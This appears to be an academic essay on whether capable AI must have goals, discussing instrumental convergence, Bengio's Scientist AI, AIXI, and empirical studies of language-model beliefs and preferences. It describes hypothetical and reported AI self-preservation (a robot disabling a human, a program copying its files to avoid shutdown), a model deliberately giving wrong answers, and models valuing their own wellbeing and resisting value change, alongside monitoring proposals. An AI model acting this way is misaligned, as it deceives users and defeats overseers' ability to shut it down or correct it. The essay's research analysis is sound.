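Bostrom separates intelligence from goals to show that a brilliant machine need not be benevolent, but several sceptics use the same separation to argue that it need not be dangerous. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), says that people who fear a robot uprising confuse intelligence with motivation, or "beliefs with desires". He argues that humans want to dominate their rivals because they are products of natural selection, a competitive process. A designed machine could just as easily be like the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip, which use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

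In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but not the goal itself, and that it no more generates a drive to dominate than horns do. The philosopher Maarten Boudry applies the point to chess in a Human Progress essay about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He writes that a chess program's goal is confined to a single game or even a single move, and that no program resists being switched off when it is about to deliver checkmate. He thinks we can even imagine an intelligence that understands things without striving for anything.

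All of them are right that intelligence does not bring a love of power, but a machine could still seek power as a means to another goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, made this reply to LeCun and Zador in an online discussion preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot can press a button that disables the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human would otherwise switch the robot off with probability *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. So it does better to press the button whenever *p* is greater than zero, even though nobody has given it an instinct for survival.

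Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they will retaliate. If retaliation would stop the robot with probability *q*, pressing the button is worth 1 − *q*, which is an improvement only if *q* is less than *p*. Russell answered that his example contained no such risk, and that he was showing where the motive could come from. LeCun said that the robot would lose its interest in survival once it had delivered the coffee, and that designers would add safeguards to its objective, just as they put brakes on cars. Russell replied that Facebook had built a powerful system to maximise clicks, and that even Facebook came to regard this as the wrong objective. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, concluded that they disagreed about whether people could make a machine's values match their own.

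By then the debate had moved away from whether the machine would have a goal, because Russell's example includes one. He once made the stronger claim that a machine has a reason to preserve its existence if you give it "any goal whatsoever". AlphaZero is a counterexample. Like the coffee robot, it has a score to maximise, but every state in the problem it solves is a board position. That problem contains no human with a switch and no button to press, so the best policy is just to play well. Turner complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the participants should have asked how likely power-seeking is to be optimal, or how likely a system is to learn it.

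Another sceptic, Heylighen (2026), rejects the separation altogether, at least for language models. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that these systems absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that their goals come from their users. But Russell's robot also got its goal from somebody else, and that did not make the goal safe. Heylighen also argues that a machine with a single overriding goal would face far too many possibilities to evaluate. Even chess, by his estimate, has about 30<sup>60</sup> possible sequences of moves, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>. AlphaZero has only one score to maximise, and it narrows the search by learning which moves are worth considering. A single goal is therefore not an obstacle in itself, though it is harder to say whether a machine could narrow its options in the same way in the world at large.

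Boudry answers Russell by proposing that every goal be conditional, so that a machine pursues it only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. The wording would need care, because a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as it can while it is running has a reason to keep running. Boudry also suggests a clause that reduces the machine's reward to zero if it resists being shut down or reprogrammed. If designers can make a machine care about this clause, the machine may well be safe to switch off. But they would have to build in that concern themselves, because on the sceptics' own view intelligence will not produce it.

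## Scientist AI: a proposal to build prediction without goals

Yoshua Bengio wants to build the kind of intelligence Boudry thought we could imagine, one that understands things without striving for anything. If beliefs and desires are distinct, as Hume thought, engineers should be able to make a machine with many accurate beliefs and no desires, and the convergence thesis would not apply to it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a machine, called Scientist AI, and Bengio has since founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. If LawZero succeeds, the pairing assumption will be false of at least one very capable machine.

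### Three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues describe agency in terms of three properties, each of which comes in degrees. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, other things being equal. They claim that an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways that worry Bostrom and Omohundro, so removing any one of them would prevent most such dangers. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals. As a further safeguard, it would have very few affordances, because it could only return probabilities and each question would have one correct probability.

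A chess program is goal-directed in this sense because it prefers winning to losing, whereas a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and learns only to give accurate probabilities, has no such preference. But if its designers give cats twice the weight of dogs, Bengio and colleagues think it has one. Preference in this sense is broader than desire in the strong sense, since this program will label too many doubtful photographs as cats but won't look for new ways to bring cats about. A machine without even this sort of preference would therefore have no desires in the strong sense.

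### Forming explanations and answering questions

The 2025 design has two parts. A "world model" generates theories about what causes what, and gives each theory a probability based on how simple it is and how well it explains the data. An "inference machine" then takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories. For example, to estimate how likely it is that it rained, given that the grass is wet, the machine has to weigh rain against other explanations, such as a sprinkler or melting snow. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one implies that a drug is poisonous, the machine should report a substantial risk rather than rely on one theory.

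Going through every theory would take far too long, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to approximate the answers, partly on examples that the world model generates. They compare this with Go, where the rules fit on one page but playing well takes a large network.

Much of the training data would be text by people, who make mistakes, lie and have their own aims. A system that learns to continue such text might pick up those aims along with the writers' knowledge. In a November talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) proposes rewriting the data so that every statement in it is true. A proven theorem would go in as a fact, while a tweet that says X would go in as "someone wrote X". The system then has to explain why someone wrote it, and one possible explanation is that X is true. This lets a user ask whether X is true, not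 just what a person would say about it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The machine would record that the society made the claim, but would probably give the claim itself a negligible probability because it fits badly with everything else. In this version of the design, a "Predictor" supplies the probabilities and an "Explainer" suggests intermediate statements for it to consider, like the steps in a proof sketch. Nobody has yet built the whole system. For example, the paper sets out what the rewriting of the data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

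### Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI

Comparing two idealised systems shows what a goal adds to prediction. Neither could run on a real computer, because both would have to evaluate every possible program.

Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor in 1964, and Bengio and colleagues take their measure of simplicity from him. It treats each computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from, and gives the data *x* the weight

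*M*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*p* : *U*(*p*) = *x*…</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>.

Here *x* is the sequence of symbols observed so far, *U* is a computer that can run any program, and *p* is a program. The sum covers every program that makes *U* print something beginning with *x*, and counts each program only up to the last bit that *U* reads before it has printed *x*. The length of *p* in bits is ℓ(*p*), and each extra bit halves a program's weight. The probability that the next symbol is *b* is *M*(*xb*) / *M*(*x*), where *xb* is *x* followed by *b*.

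Suppose that only two programs fit everything seen so far. In the shorter one, the engineer shuts our machine down at six o'clock. In the other, which is two bits longer, she forgets. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the predictor assigns a probability of 0.8 to a shutdown and 0.2 to her forgetting. If the machine is still on after six o'clock, the predictor discards the shorter program. It changes its hypotheses to fit the world, as beliefs should, and nothing in the formula ranks futures by how desirable they are.

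Marcus Hutter's AIXI, first described in 2000, uses the same kind of prediction to choose actions. At step *k* it takes the action

*a<sub>k</sub>* = arg max<sub>*a<sub>k</sub>*</sub> Σ<sub>*o<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub>*</sub> … max<sub>*a<sub>m</sub>*</sub> Σ<sub>*o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>*</sub> (*r<sub>k</sub>* + … + *r<sub>m</sub>*) Σ<sub>*q* : *U*(*q*, *a*<sub>1</sub>…*a<sub>m</sub>*) = *o*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub>…*o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>*</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>.

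The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for an action, an observation and a reward, and their subscripts give the step at which each occurs. The last step AIXI considers is *m*. Each *q* is a program for a possible environment, which takes in actions and outputs observations and rewards, and ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is Solomonoff's, except that the programs now respond to actions, and the sum gives a weight to each possible course of events. The bracket multiplies that weight by the total reward AIXI would receive. The other sums add up the results over everything AIXI might observe. Each "max" means that AIXI is assumed to choose the best action at a later step, and "arg max" picks out the best action now. This is expected utility with total reward in place of Gallow's *D*.

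Suppose AIXI will receive a reward of 10 if the calculation is finished by morning, and that copying its files would guarantee this. If it leaves the files alone, the calculation finishes only if the engineer forgets, so its expected reward is 0.2 × 10 = 2. Copying them raises the expected reward to 10, so AIXI copies them. Solomonoff's predictor can have the same two hypotheses with the same probabilities, but it has no rewards and chooses no actions, so it only outputs a probability of 0.8 that the engineer will remember. Putting a minus sign in front of the bracket would make AIXI avoid reward instead of seeking it, without changing its hypotheses about the world.

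### Why agents need models but models need not have goals

Hutter designed AIXI to include a predictor. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a broad range of goals must contain a model of its environment, even if its designers never gave it one.

They consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see the current state and could get from any state to any other. The effects of an action may depend on chance, but the probabilities never change. Someone gives the agent a goal made up of a series of subgoals, such as reaching the workshop, then repairing a pump, then returning. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to some depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Now let *P* be the true probability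 that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Given only the agent's choices, we can work out an estimate *P̂* with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, suppose *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. The estimate is within about 0.24 of the truth if the agent can handle 11 subgoals, and within about 0.075 if it can handle 101.

In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two goals that it cannot achieve together. For example, a robot with an unreliable light switch might have to commit beforehand to making the light come on either at least seven times in ten presses or at most six times. A competent robot will commit to whichever is likelier, so by varying the numbers, we can find out how reliable the switch is without pressing it. Richens and colleagues also tried a version of this method on agents in a random environment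 with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The models recovered from them were still fairly accurate on average, and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The result does not hold for an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. Such an agent can choose perfectly without a model, and its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues left open whether the result holds when an agent cannot see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to that case.

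The theorem does not imply the converse, that anything with a model has goals. In the theorem, whoever tests the agent supplies the goals, and the proof recovers the model from those goals and the agent's choices. Planning works out what to do from a model and a goal, and we can often infer someone's goal from a model and their behaviour. But a model alone determines neither a goal nor any behaviour. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model can help with any well-defined objective, which is also a reason to think that it favours none of them.

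The theorem matters for how engineers acquire a world model. If they train an agent to succeed at many long tasks, they will get one, but inside a system that pursues goals. Bengio plans to train the model directly instead.

### Whether training could leave a goal behind

Solomonoff's predictor has no goals because its formula includes none, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a neural network that only approximates such a predictor. Ngo argued that training can give a system desires by changing its parameters, so Bengio has to explain why training would not give the Predictor desires.

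Part of the explanation is a restriction on training that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. Engineers may reward the Predictor for agreeing with what a fixed set of data supports, but never for what happens after people read its answers. This rules out both reinforcement learning from real-world results and keeping whichever version of the Predictor proves most accurate in use. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as engineers don't reward it for producing good effects.

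The explanation also relies on predictors with hidden goals being extremely rare. In his November 2025 talk, Bengio supposed that only about one move in a hundred is good at each turn in Go, and that a player needs about a hundred good moves to win. Random play would then win with a probability of 0.01<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>−200</sup>. Steering the world towards a goal against human opposition would also take a long series of well-chosen outputs, so he concluded that agentic predictors are an exponentially small fraction of all possible predictors.

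The 2026 paper gives an example in which the Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, the Predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them, or 10,000 errors in all. If one predictor in a hundred would make any given error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction of 10<sup>−20,000</sup> of predictors would make all of them.

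AlphaZero shows why these numbers are not enough. By the same reckoning, winning ways to play Go are just as rare, and AlphaZero found one because its training rewarded winning. Accurate predictors are very rare too, and the whole proposal depends on training to find one. What matters is whether training has any tendency to find the dangerous ones, and the main theorem of the 2026 paper makes this explicit:

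P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

To define *R*, we sort predictors into groups by how far they are from the training target. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction in a group. If *R* were 10<sup>−12</sup> and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

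The theorem takes only a few lines to prove, and the hard part is showing that *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because nothing in training favours the dangerous predictors, and *R* because danger requires so many coordinated errors. They acknowledge that they have not shown *R* to be small in any specific scenario. The calculation for the chatbot is a weak guide, since one mistaken belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, might produce thousands of the errors at once. If one predictor in a hundred had a belief like that, the fraction would be closer to 10<sup>−2</sup> than to 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. The theorem does not assume that the errors are independent, but without independence we need another way to estimate *R*. Turner and colleagues faced a similar problem when they counted reward functions to show that most favour survival, because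 we cannot infer from such a count what training will favour.

Another worry, raised by Paul Christiano in 2016, is that the theories themselves might contain goals. A theory could explain the data well and also include an agent that skews the theory's predictions for its own purposes. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that the instructions for such an agent would make the theory longer. Ten more bits would make it 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times less probable before any data are considered, and the agent's scheming would tend to make the predictions worse. This is a good reason to doubt that such theories will dominate, though Bengio and colleagues say the problem needs more research.

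### Where a goal could come back in

Even if the Predictor has no goals, people may need goals to use it. Solomonoff's predictor considers every program and takes data as it arrives, so it never has to choose which hypotheses to consider or which data to collect, but a real scientist has to choose which experiments to run. Carlsmith suggested for this reason that planning might help even a system that only makes predictions.

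In the 2025 proposal, the machine would rate possible experiments by how much each is likely to reduce its uncertainty about which theory is correct, and humans could decide which to perform. In the 2026 version, ordinary code around the Predictor, called a scaffold, can run searches and use other tools. For any learned component that chooses between tools, success must mean only a more accurate answer. The system therefore has a goal, but that goal lies in the loop of code around the Predictor. It could still cause trouble, because tampering with the measuring instrument is one way to reduce uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues would exclude such tampering from the experiments that the machine may consider. The Explainer also chooses which statements the Predictor should think about. This choice is part of the prediction itself, but like AlphaZero's choice of which moves to examine, it is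 about how to carry out a calculation and gives the system no goal concerning the outside world.

A more difficult problem arises when a prediction affects what it predicts. Suppose that customers will take their money out of a bank if the Predictor says it is likely to fail. A forecast of a 90 per cent chance of failure might then prove accurate, but so might a forecast of 5 per cent. The 2025 paper suggests asking the Predictor what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues instead look for a forecast *q* that satisfies

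*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*)),

where *Q* is the Predictor's probability for the event *y* in the situation *x*, and "do" means that someone actually releases the forecast. The Predictor must still stand by the forecast after taking into account the effect of publishing it. Both forecasts about the bank might pass this test. The scaffold would then choose between them by a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the one that leads to less harm. Here too the goal lies in the loop.

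The Predictor itself would have the goal if its training had rewarded forecasts for being right after people saw them. A machine that aimed at long-run accuracy would have a reason to make the world more predictable, and consequence-invariance is meant to prevent such an aim from developing. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. If the Predictor forecasts a chance between 1/4 and 3/4 that the marker will move right, that becomes the actual chance. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so the Predictor could push the marker towards a particular spot without losing accuracy. If it treats mirror-image futures alike, as an ideal Predictor would, it cannot always push towards the spot five steps right of the centre, because it would have to push just as hard towards the spot five steps left. But it could still always push towards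 the centre, which is its own mirror image. The condition therefore excludes many goals but not all of them.

A Predictor with no goals can also describe what something with goals would do. We could ask it how a program would behave if it wanted to finish a calculation by morning and knew that an engineer was coming to shut it down at six. A good answer would be that the program would copy its files to another machine. The Predictor can give this answer without resisting shutdown itself, since the goal belongs to the program we described. But the answer also gives a plan for resisting shutdown to a user who wants a calculation finished, so the user's goal can create the danger. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that asking for plans could bring back the dangers of instrumental goals, even without any reward. They proposed using another copy of Scientist AI to estimate the harm from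 releasing an answer and withhold it if the risk is too high.

The user need not read the plan. A short program could ask the Predictor what an agent with a certain goal would do next, take that action, report the result back, and repeat. This is much like connecting Armstrong's Oracle to a simpler AI that has a goal, or adding the rewards and choice of actions that turn Solomonoff's predictor into AIXI. The user would have put the goal in the loop, but the complete system would still have a desire in the strong sense. If its goal were to finish the calculation, it would have the usual reason to copy its files. Bengio and colleagues recognise this possibility in both papers. In 2025 they said that preventing misuse would also take laws and treaties, and the 2026 theorem does not cover misuse or the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor. Since companies already sell agents,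 we should expect somebody to write such a loop.

Bengio's main response is to use Scientist AI to guard agents that other people build. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, he suggested that it could monitor untrusted agents and reject their dangerous outputs. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would forecast what the patch would do, people would decide which harms count and how much risk to accept, and the scaffold would block any action above that limit. Such a guard has a desire only in the weak sense that the thermostat does. It would not resist being switched off, so its designers would also have to keep the switch out of the agent's reach.

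## Language models: whether beliefs can be attributed without desires

Bengio's proposal assumes that engineers could build a machine with beliefs and no desires. Some philosophers would object because they think we can credit a thing with beliefs only if we also credit it with desires. People already attribute beliefs to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, when they say that a chatbot thinks it is still last year or knows the capital of Peru. If these philosophers are right, anyone who talks this way may seem to have already accepted the pairing assumption.

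### Interpretationism and Stalnaker's definitions

The package view usually goes with interpretationism, which holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge such explanations by how accurate their predictions are, how many different circumstances they cover, and how easily we can derive them. An ancient thinker might have said that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground. That explanation is easy to apply, but we have no independent way to tell when the apple has the desire, so it predicts almost nothing. If we say that a woman bought a coffee because she wanted one, we can also predict that she will not want more after several cups and may want one again tomorrow. Atomic physics might predict her behaviour better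 in principle, but nobody could carry out the calculation.

Interpretationists do not require consciousness or any particular internal structure, so they can attribute desires to very simple creatures. Lederman and Mahowald point out that spiders and fish have desires on many views, though few people worry about superintelligent fish. Lederman and Mahowald think an interpretationist can also make a case that language models have beliefs. If you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and then ask about Lu, it may answer that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The model's training and internal numbers fully explain these answers, but we can derive them far more easily by assuming that the model believes what you told it and has some general beliefs about professors.

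Robert Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire, quoted in Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), show why an interpretationist cannot attribute either state without the other. To desire *P* is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring *P* about if one's beliefs were true. To believe *P* is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if *P* and one's other beliefs were true. If the woman with the bare cupboard believes that the shop is open, then on Stalnaker's account she is disposed to do things, such as walking to the shop, that would get her the food she wants if it is open. If she had no desires, no action would satisfy them better than any other, so her dispositions could not make it true that she believed the shop was open rather than shut.

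An interpretationist will therefore say that we were wrong to describe the program at six o'clock as having two accurate beliefs and no goal. On this view, the program must want something, perhaps to give true answers, because it prints its beliefs when someone asks. Bengio's Predictor would likewise want to report accurate probabilities.

These desires are a little more than desires in the weak sense, because they have to combine with beliefs. If the program came to believe that the engineer was coming at seven, it would print "seven". But a desire in the strong sense produces new means in many situations, and Stalnaker's definitions don't imply that this one would. If someone unplugged the printer, the program might look for another way to deliver its answer, or it might do nothing. An interpretationist should attribute the desire that best predicts what the program does. If it does nothing,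 that desire is to return an answer when a question arrives and the printer works. AlphaZero's desire to return a good move was of this kind, and it gave AlphaZero no reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. So interpretationism implies that anything with beliefs has desires, but these may be too narrow for the convergence thesis to apply.

### Representations inside the model

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a system believes *P* if it contains an internal state that represents *P* and plays the right causal role. This makes it easier to identify beliefs and desires separately, since a researcher can search for a state that represents the world without first deciding what the system is trying to do.

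Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world. They take several philosophical theories of representation and check whether models meet each theory's conditions, such as having inner states that carry information about the world or that affect what the system does. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists named squares, such as F5 and D6, but didn't include the rules or describe the board. Li and colleagues then trained a second program, called a probe, to guess from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time.

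A probe might pick up information that the model never uses. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the internal activity so that it represented a different board, and the model changed its predicted moves to match. Researchers later traced longer causal chains in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When it writes rhyming verse, for instance, it activates features for a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends with that word.

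Othello-GPT is also a good test of whether a system can have representations without desires. Li and colleagues trained it to predict moves, and it learned to give legal moves high probabilities, but the training did not reward winning. It has a map of the board, in Jebari and Lundborg's sense, but not the destination that an Othello player would have. An interpretationist can still say that it wants to name legal moves, while a representationalist can report what the probe found and leave that question open. However, Goldstein and Levinstein note that even for Fodor, an inner state counts as a belief only if it plays the right part in a larger system, and that belief generally cannot be separated entirely from desire. They consider the evidence for representation strong but the evidence for desire inconclusive.

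### Doubts about what a language model wants

The best evidence that language models have desires comes from agents, which are language models connected to tools such as web browsers and code editors. A coding agent breaks a job into parts, writes the code, runs tests, and tries something else when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is natural to explain this behavior by saying that the agent has beliefs about the code and a desire to meet the user's specification.

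The user's prompt sets a language model agent's goal, so the desire we attribute to the agent comes from somebody's instructions. Many agents also start each session with no memory of the last one. An agent's behaviour is shaped by several influences, including the text it first learned from, later training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. These may produce competing tendencies with no clear order among them.

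Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, which is hard to reconcile with a single goal that it pursues by many means. They suggest two answers. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent. If you ask a model for a poem today and a game of chess tomorrow, the agent playing chess wants to beat you but has no interest in poetry. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour, and to achieve it the model sometimes says things it does not believe.

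These answers have very different consequences for the argument about AI risk. If each conversation has its own agent, the agent's desires end with the conversation, like those of Carlsmith's agent that plans only while it has a task. Developers can make such an agent last longer, though, by letting it keep notes between sessions. A lasting desire to please users would be closer to what Bostrom had in mind, because it would carry over from one task to the next and could lead the model to new ways of pleasing them, including flattery and lies. But such a desire is easy to attribute too freely, since nearly anything a chatbot says could please somebody. The hypothesis therefore needs to predict what the model will do when, for example, the truth would please the user less than a lie.

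### One action and many explanations

Even when a model's behaviour is stable, we may not be able to tell what it believes and wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets you work out the third. They discuss a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may want to play and either believe that whining will mislead its owner or have learned only that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by looking plainly sceptical. If the dog keeps whining, it is probably not thinking about what its owner believes.

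We know roughly what a dog wants, since animals mostly feed, flee, fight and mate. Smith and colleagues point out that with a language model, we are often unsure about both the beliefs and the goals. The same problem arises for the program at six o'clock. Suppose it does nothing and the engineer switches it off. Each pair of belief and goal below explains why it did nothing.

| What the program believes | What it wants | Would it copy its files if it learned of the shutdown and of a safe way to copy them? |
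|---|---|---|
| The engineer is coming, and copying would keep it running | Only to answer questions when someone asks | No |
| Nobody is coming | To finish a calculation by morning | Yes |
| The engineer is coming, and nothing can prevent the shutdown | To finish a calculation by morning | Yes |
| The engineer is coming, and wants the program to stop | To do what the engineer wants | No |

Shutting down without resistance is therefore weak evidence that a machine has no desire in the strong sense. An attempt to copy the files would also be ambiguous, since a program that wanted only to follow instructions might believe that somebody had asked for a backup.

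Smith and colleagues found a real case of this kind. Other researchers had written a test question about viruses and told the model to reply with a single letter. They also told it that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon, while a wrong one would make the project fail. When Smith and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemma 3 27B, it often gave a wrong letter and then added that its answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan. A model that knowingly gives a wrong letter seems to be deceiving the user to prevent harm, but a competent liar would not reveal the lie. Smith and colleagues think the model probably had conflicting tendencies to refuse and to obey the instruction to give a letter, though they allow that it may have wanted to deceive and failed to suppress its habit of adding disclaimers.

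Changing the prompt does not always settle the matter, because it may also change the model's beliefs. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed what it believed about itself. By contrast, in more theatrical scenarios, telling it to stop roleplaying nearly always made it stop.

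### Coherent beliefs under assigned goals

One way to avoid the problem is to fix the goal and look for the belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number for how strongly a model believes something could predict its answers to many different questions. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a given player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher result.

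For each case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 answers. One was a numerical probability, two were rougher judgments of likelihood, and 13 were decisions, such as whether to test the patient. In 12 of the decisions, the prompt told the model how to weigh the outcomes. A bet might win *r* points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise. If *z* is the probability of disease, the expected gain is

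*zr* − (1 − *z*),

which is positive when *z* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). With *r* = 4, the model should therefore accept the bet if it thinks the chance of disease is above 20 per cent. Other prompts posed the same choice by saying that a missed case was *r* times as bad as a false alarm, or by stating the 20 per cent threshold outright. The values of *r* were 2, 4, 9 and 19.

Smolin and Wilder then treated *z* as a hidden quantity and estimated it from some of a model's answers in order to predict the others. For each decision *j*, they assumed that

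logit Pr(the model acts) = α<sub>*j*</sub> + β<sub>*j*</sub> logit(*z*),

where logit(*z*) is the logarithm of *z*/(1 − *z*) and β<sub>*j*</sub> is positive. In words, a stronger belief always makes the action more likely, and the fitted numbers α<sub>*j*</sub> and β<sub>*j*</sub> determine how strong the belief has to be and how sharply the model switches. If a model had answered each question in an unrelated way, no value of *z* could have predicted much.

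For the most capable models, the predictions ranked between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50. They remained good when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three ways of posing the choice, or two of the three areas, and applied it to the third. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to wording. They often acted only on a stronger belief when the prompt described the action as a bet.

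This is good evidence that capable models have something that works like a belief, at least in decisions of this kind. It is much weaker evidence about what they want, because in 12 of the 13 decisions the experimenters supplied the payoffs. They paired the same belief about a patient with different payoffs, and the strongest models adjusted their decisions accordingly, which is what we should expect if beliefs and desires are distinct, as Hume thought. The only desire we need to attribute to the models across all these prompts is the desire to do what the prompt asks.

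Smolin and Wilder also looked at whether the belief belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. They had two models reason about each case five times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. The line of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to a given case. Answers given after one line of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made after another, though usually less well than decisions made after the same one. So Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion of one agent per conversation seems partly right for beliefs, since conversations with the same model start from much the same opinions but can come to differ.

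### Coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, went after the desires directly. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues then tried to fit a utility to each outcome. They supposed that an outcome *x* has an average utility μ<sub>*x*</sub> with some random variation σ<sub>*x*</sub>², so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

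P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* is ahead by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle of preferences like that of Omohundro's driver, who went in circles between three cities. If a model chose by tossing a coin, one in four sets would form such a cycle. Larger models also tended to value a gamble at about the average of what it might yield, and to value intermediate situations by where they were likely to lead. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per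 cent of the time.

The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences had changed more, which resembles Bostrom's goal-content integrity. Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models actively resist such changes, but they conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

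Part of that coherence may come from forcing the models to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 models could also answer that they had no preference or that it depended. They gave these neutral answers to between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the questions about their stated preferences, depending on the model. A forced choice can make an indifferent model appear to have preferences, and an indifferent agent has no reason to seek power.

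Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether the choices reflect a single ranking. They asked seven models to compare 50 jokes, 50 cities by population, 50 isotopes by half-life, and 50 people whom a runaway car might hit. One OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. A group of voters can produce such a cycle even when each voter is consistent, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model likewise combines several consistent rankings. Mixtures of rankings often predicted the choices better than one ranking did. For the car dilemmas, predicting DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices took the equivalent of nearly five rankings, while one was enough for Gemma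 4 31B.

This does not refute Mazeika and colleagues outright. Chawla and colleagues mainly looked for a subtler fault than cycles. Suppose a model has one ranking and equally noisy scores. If it picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, and B over C 90 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 90 per cent of the time. Picking A over C only 60 per cent of the time would break this rule without creating a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes, so their formula can fit some of these violations, though not a true cycle like the one with the athlete. But if a model does switch between rankings, a user may see behaviour that the average does not show, and it becomes harder to say which ranking is the model's desire.

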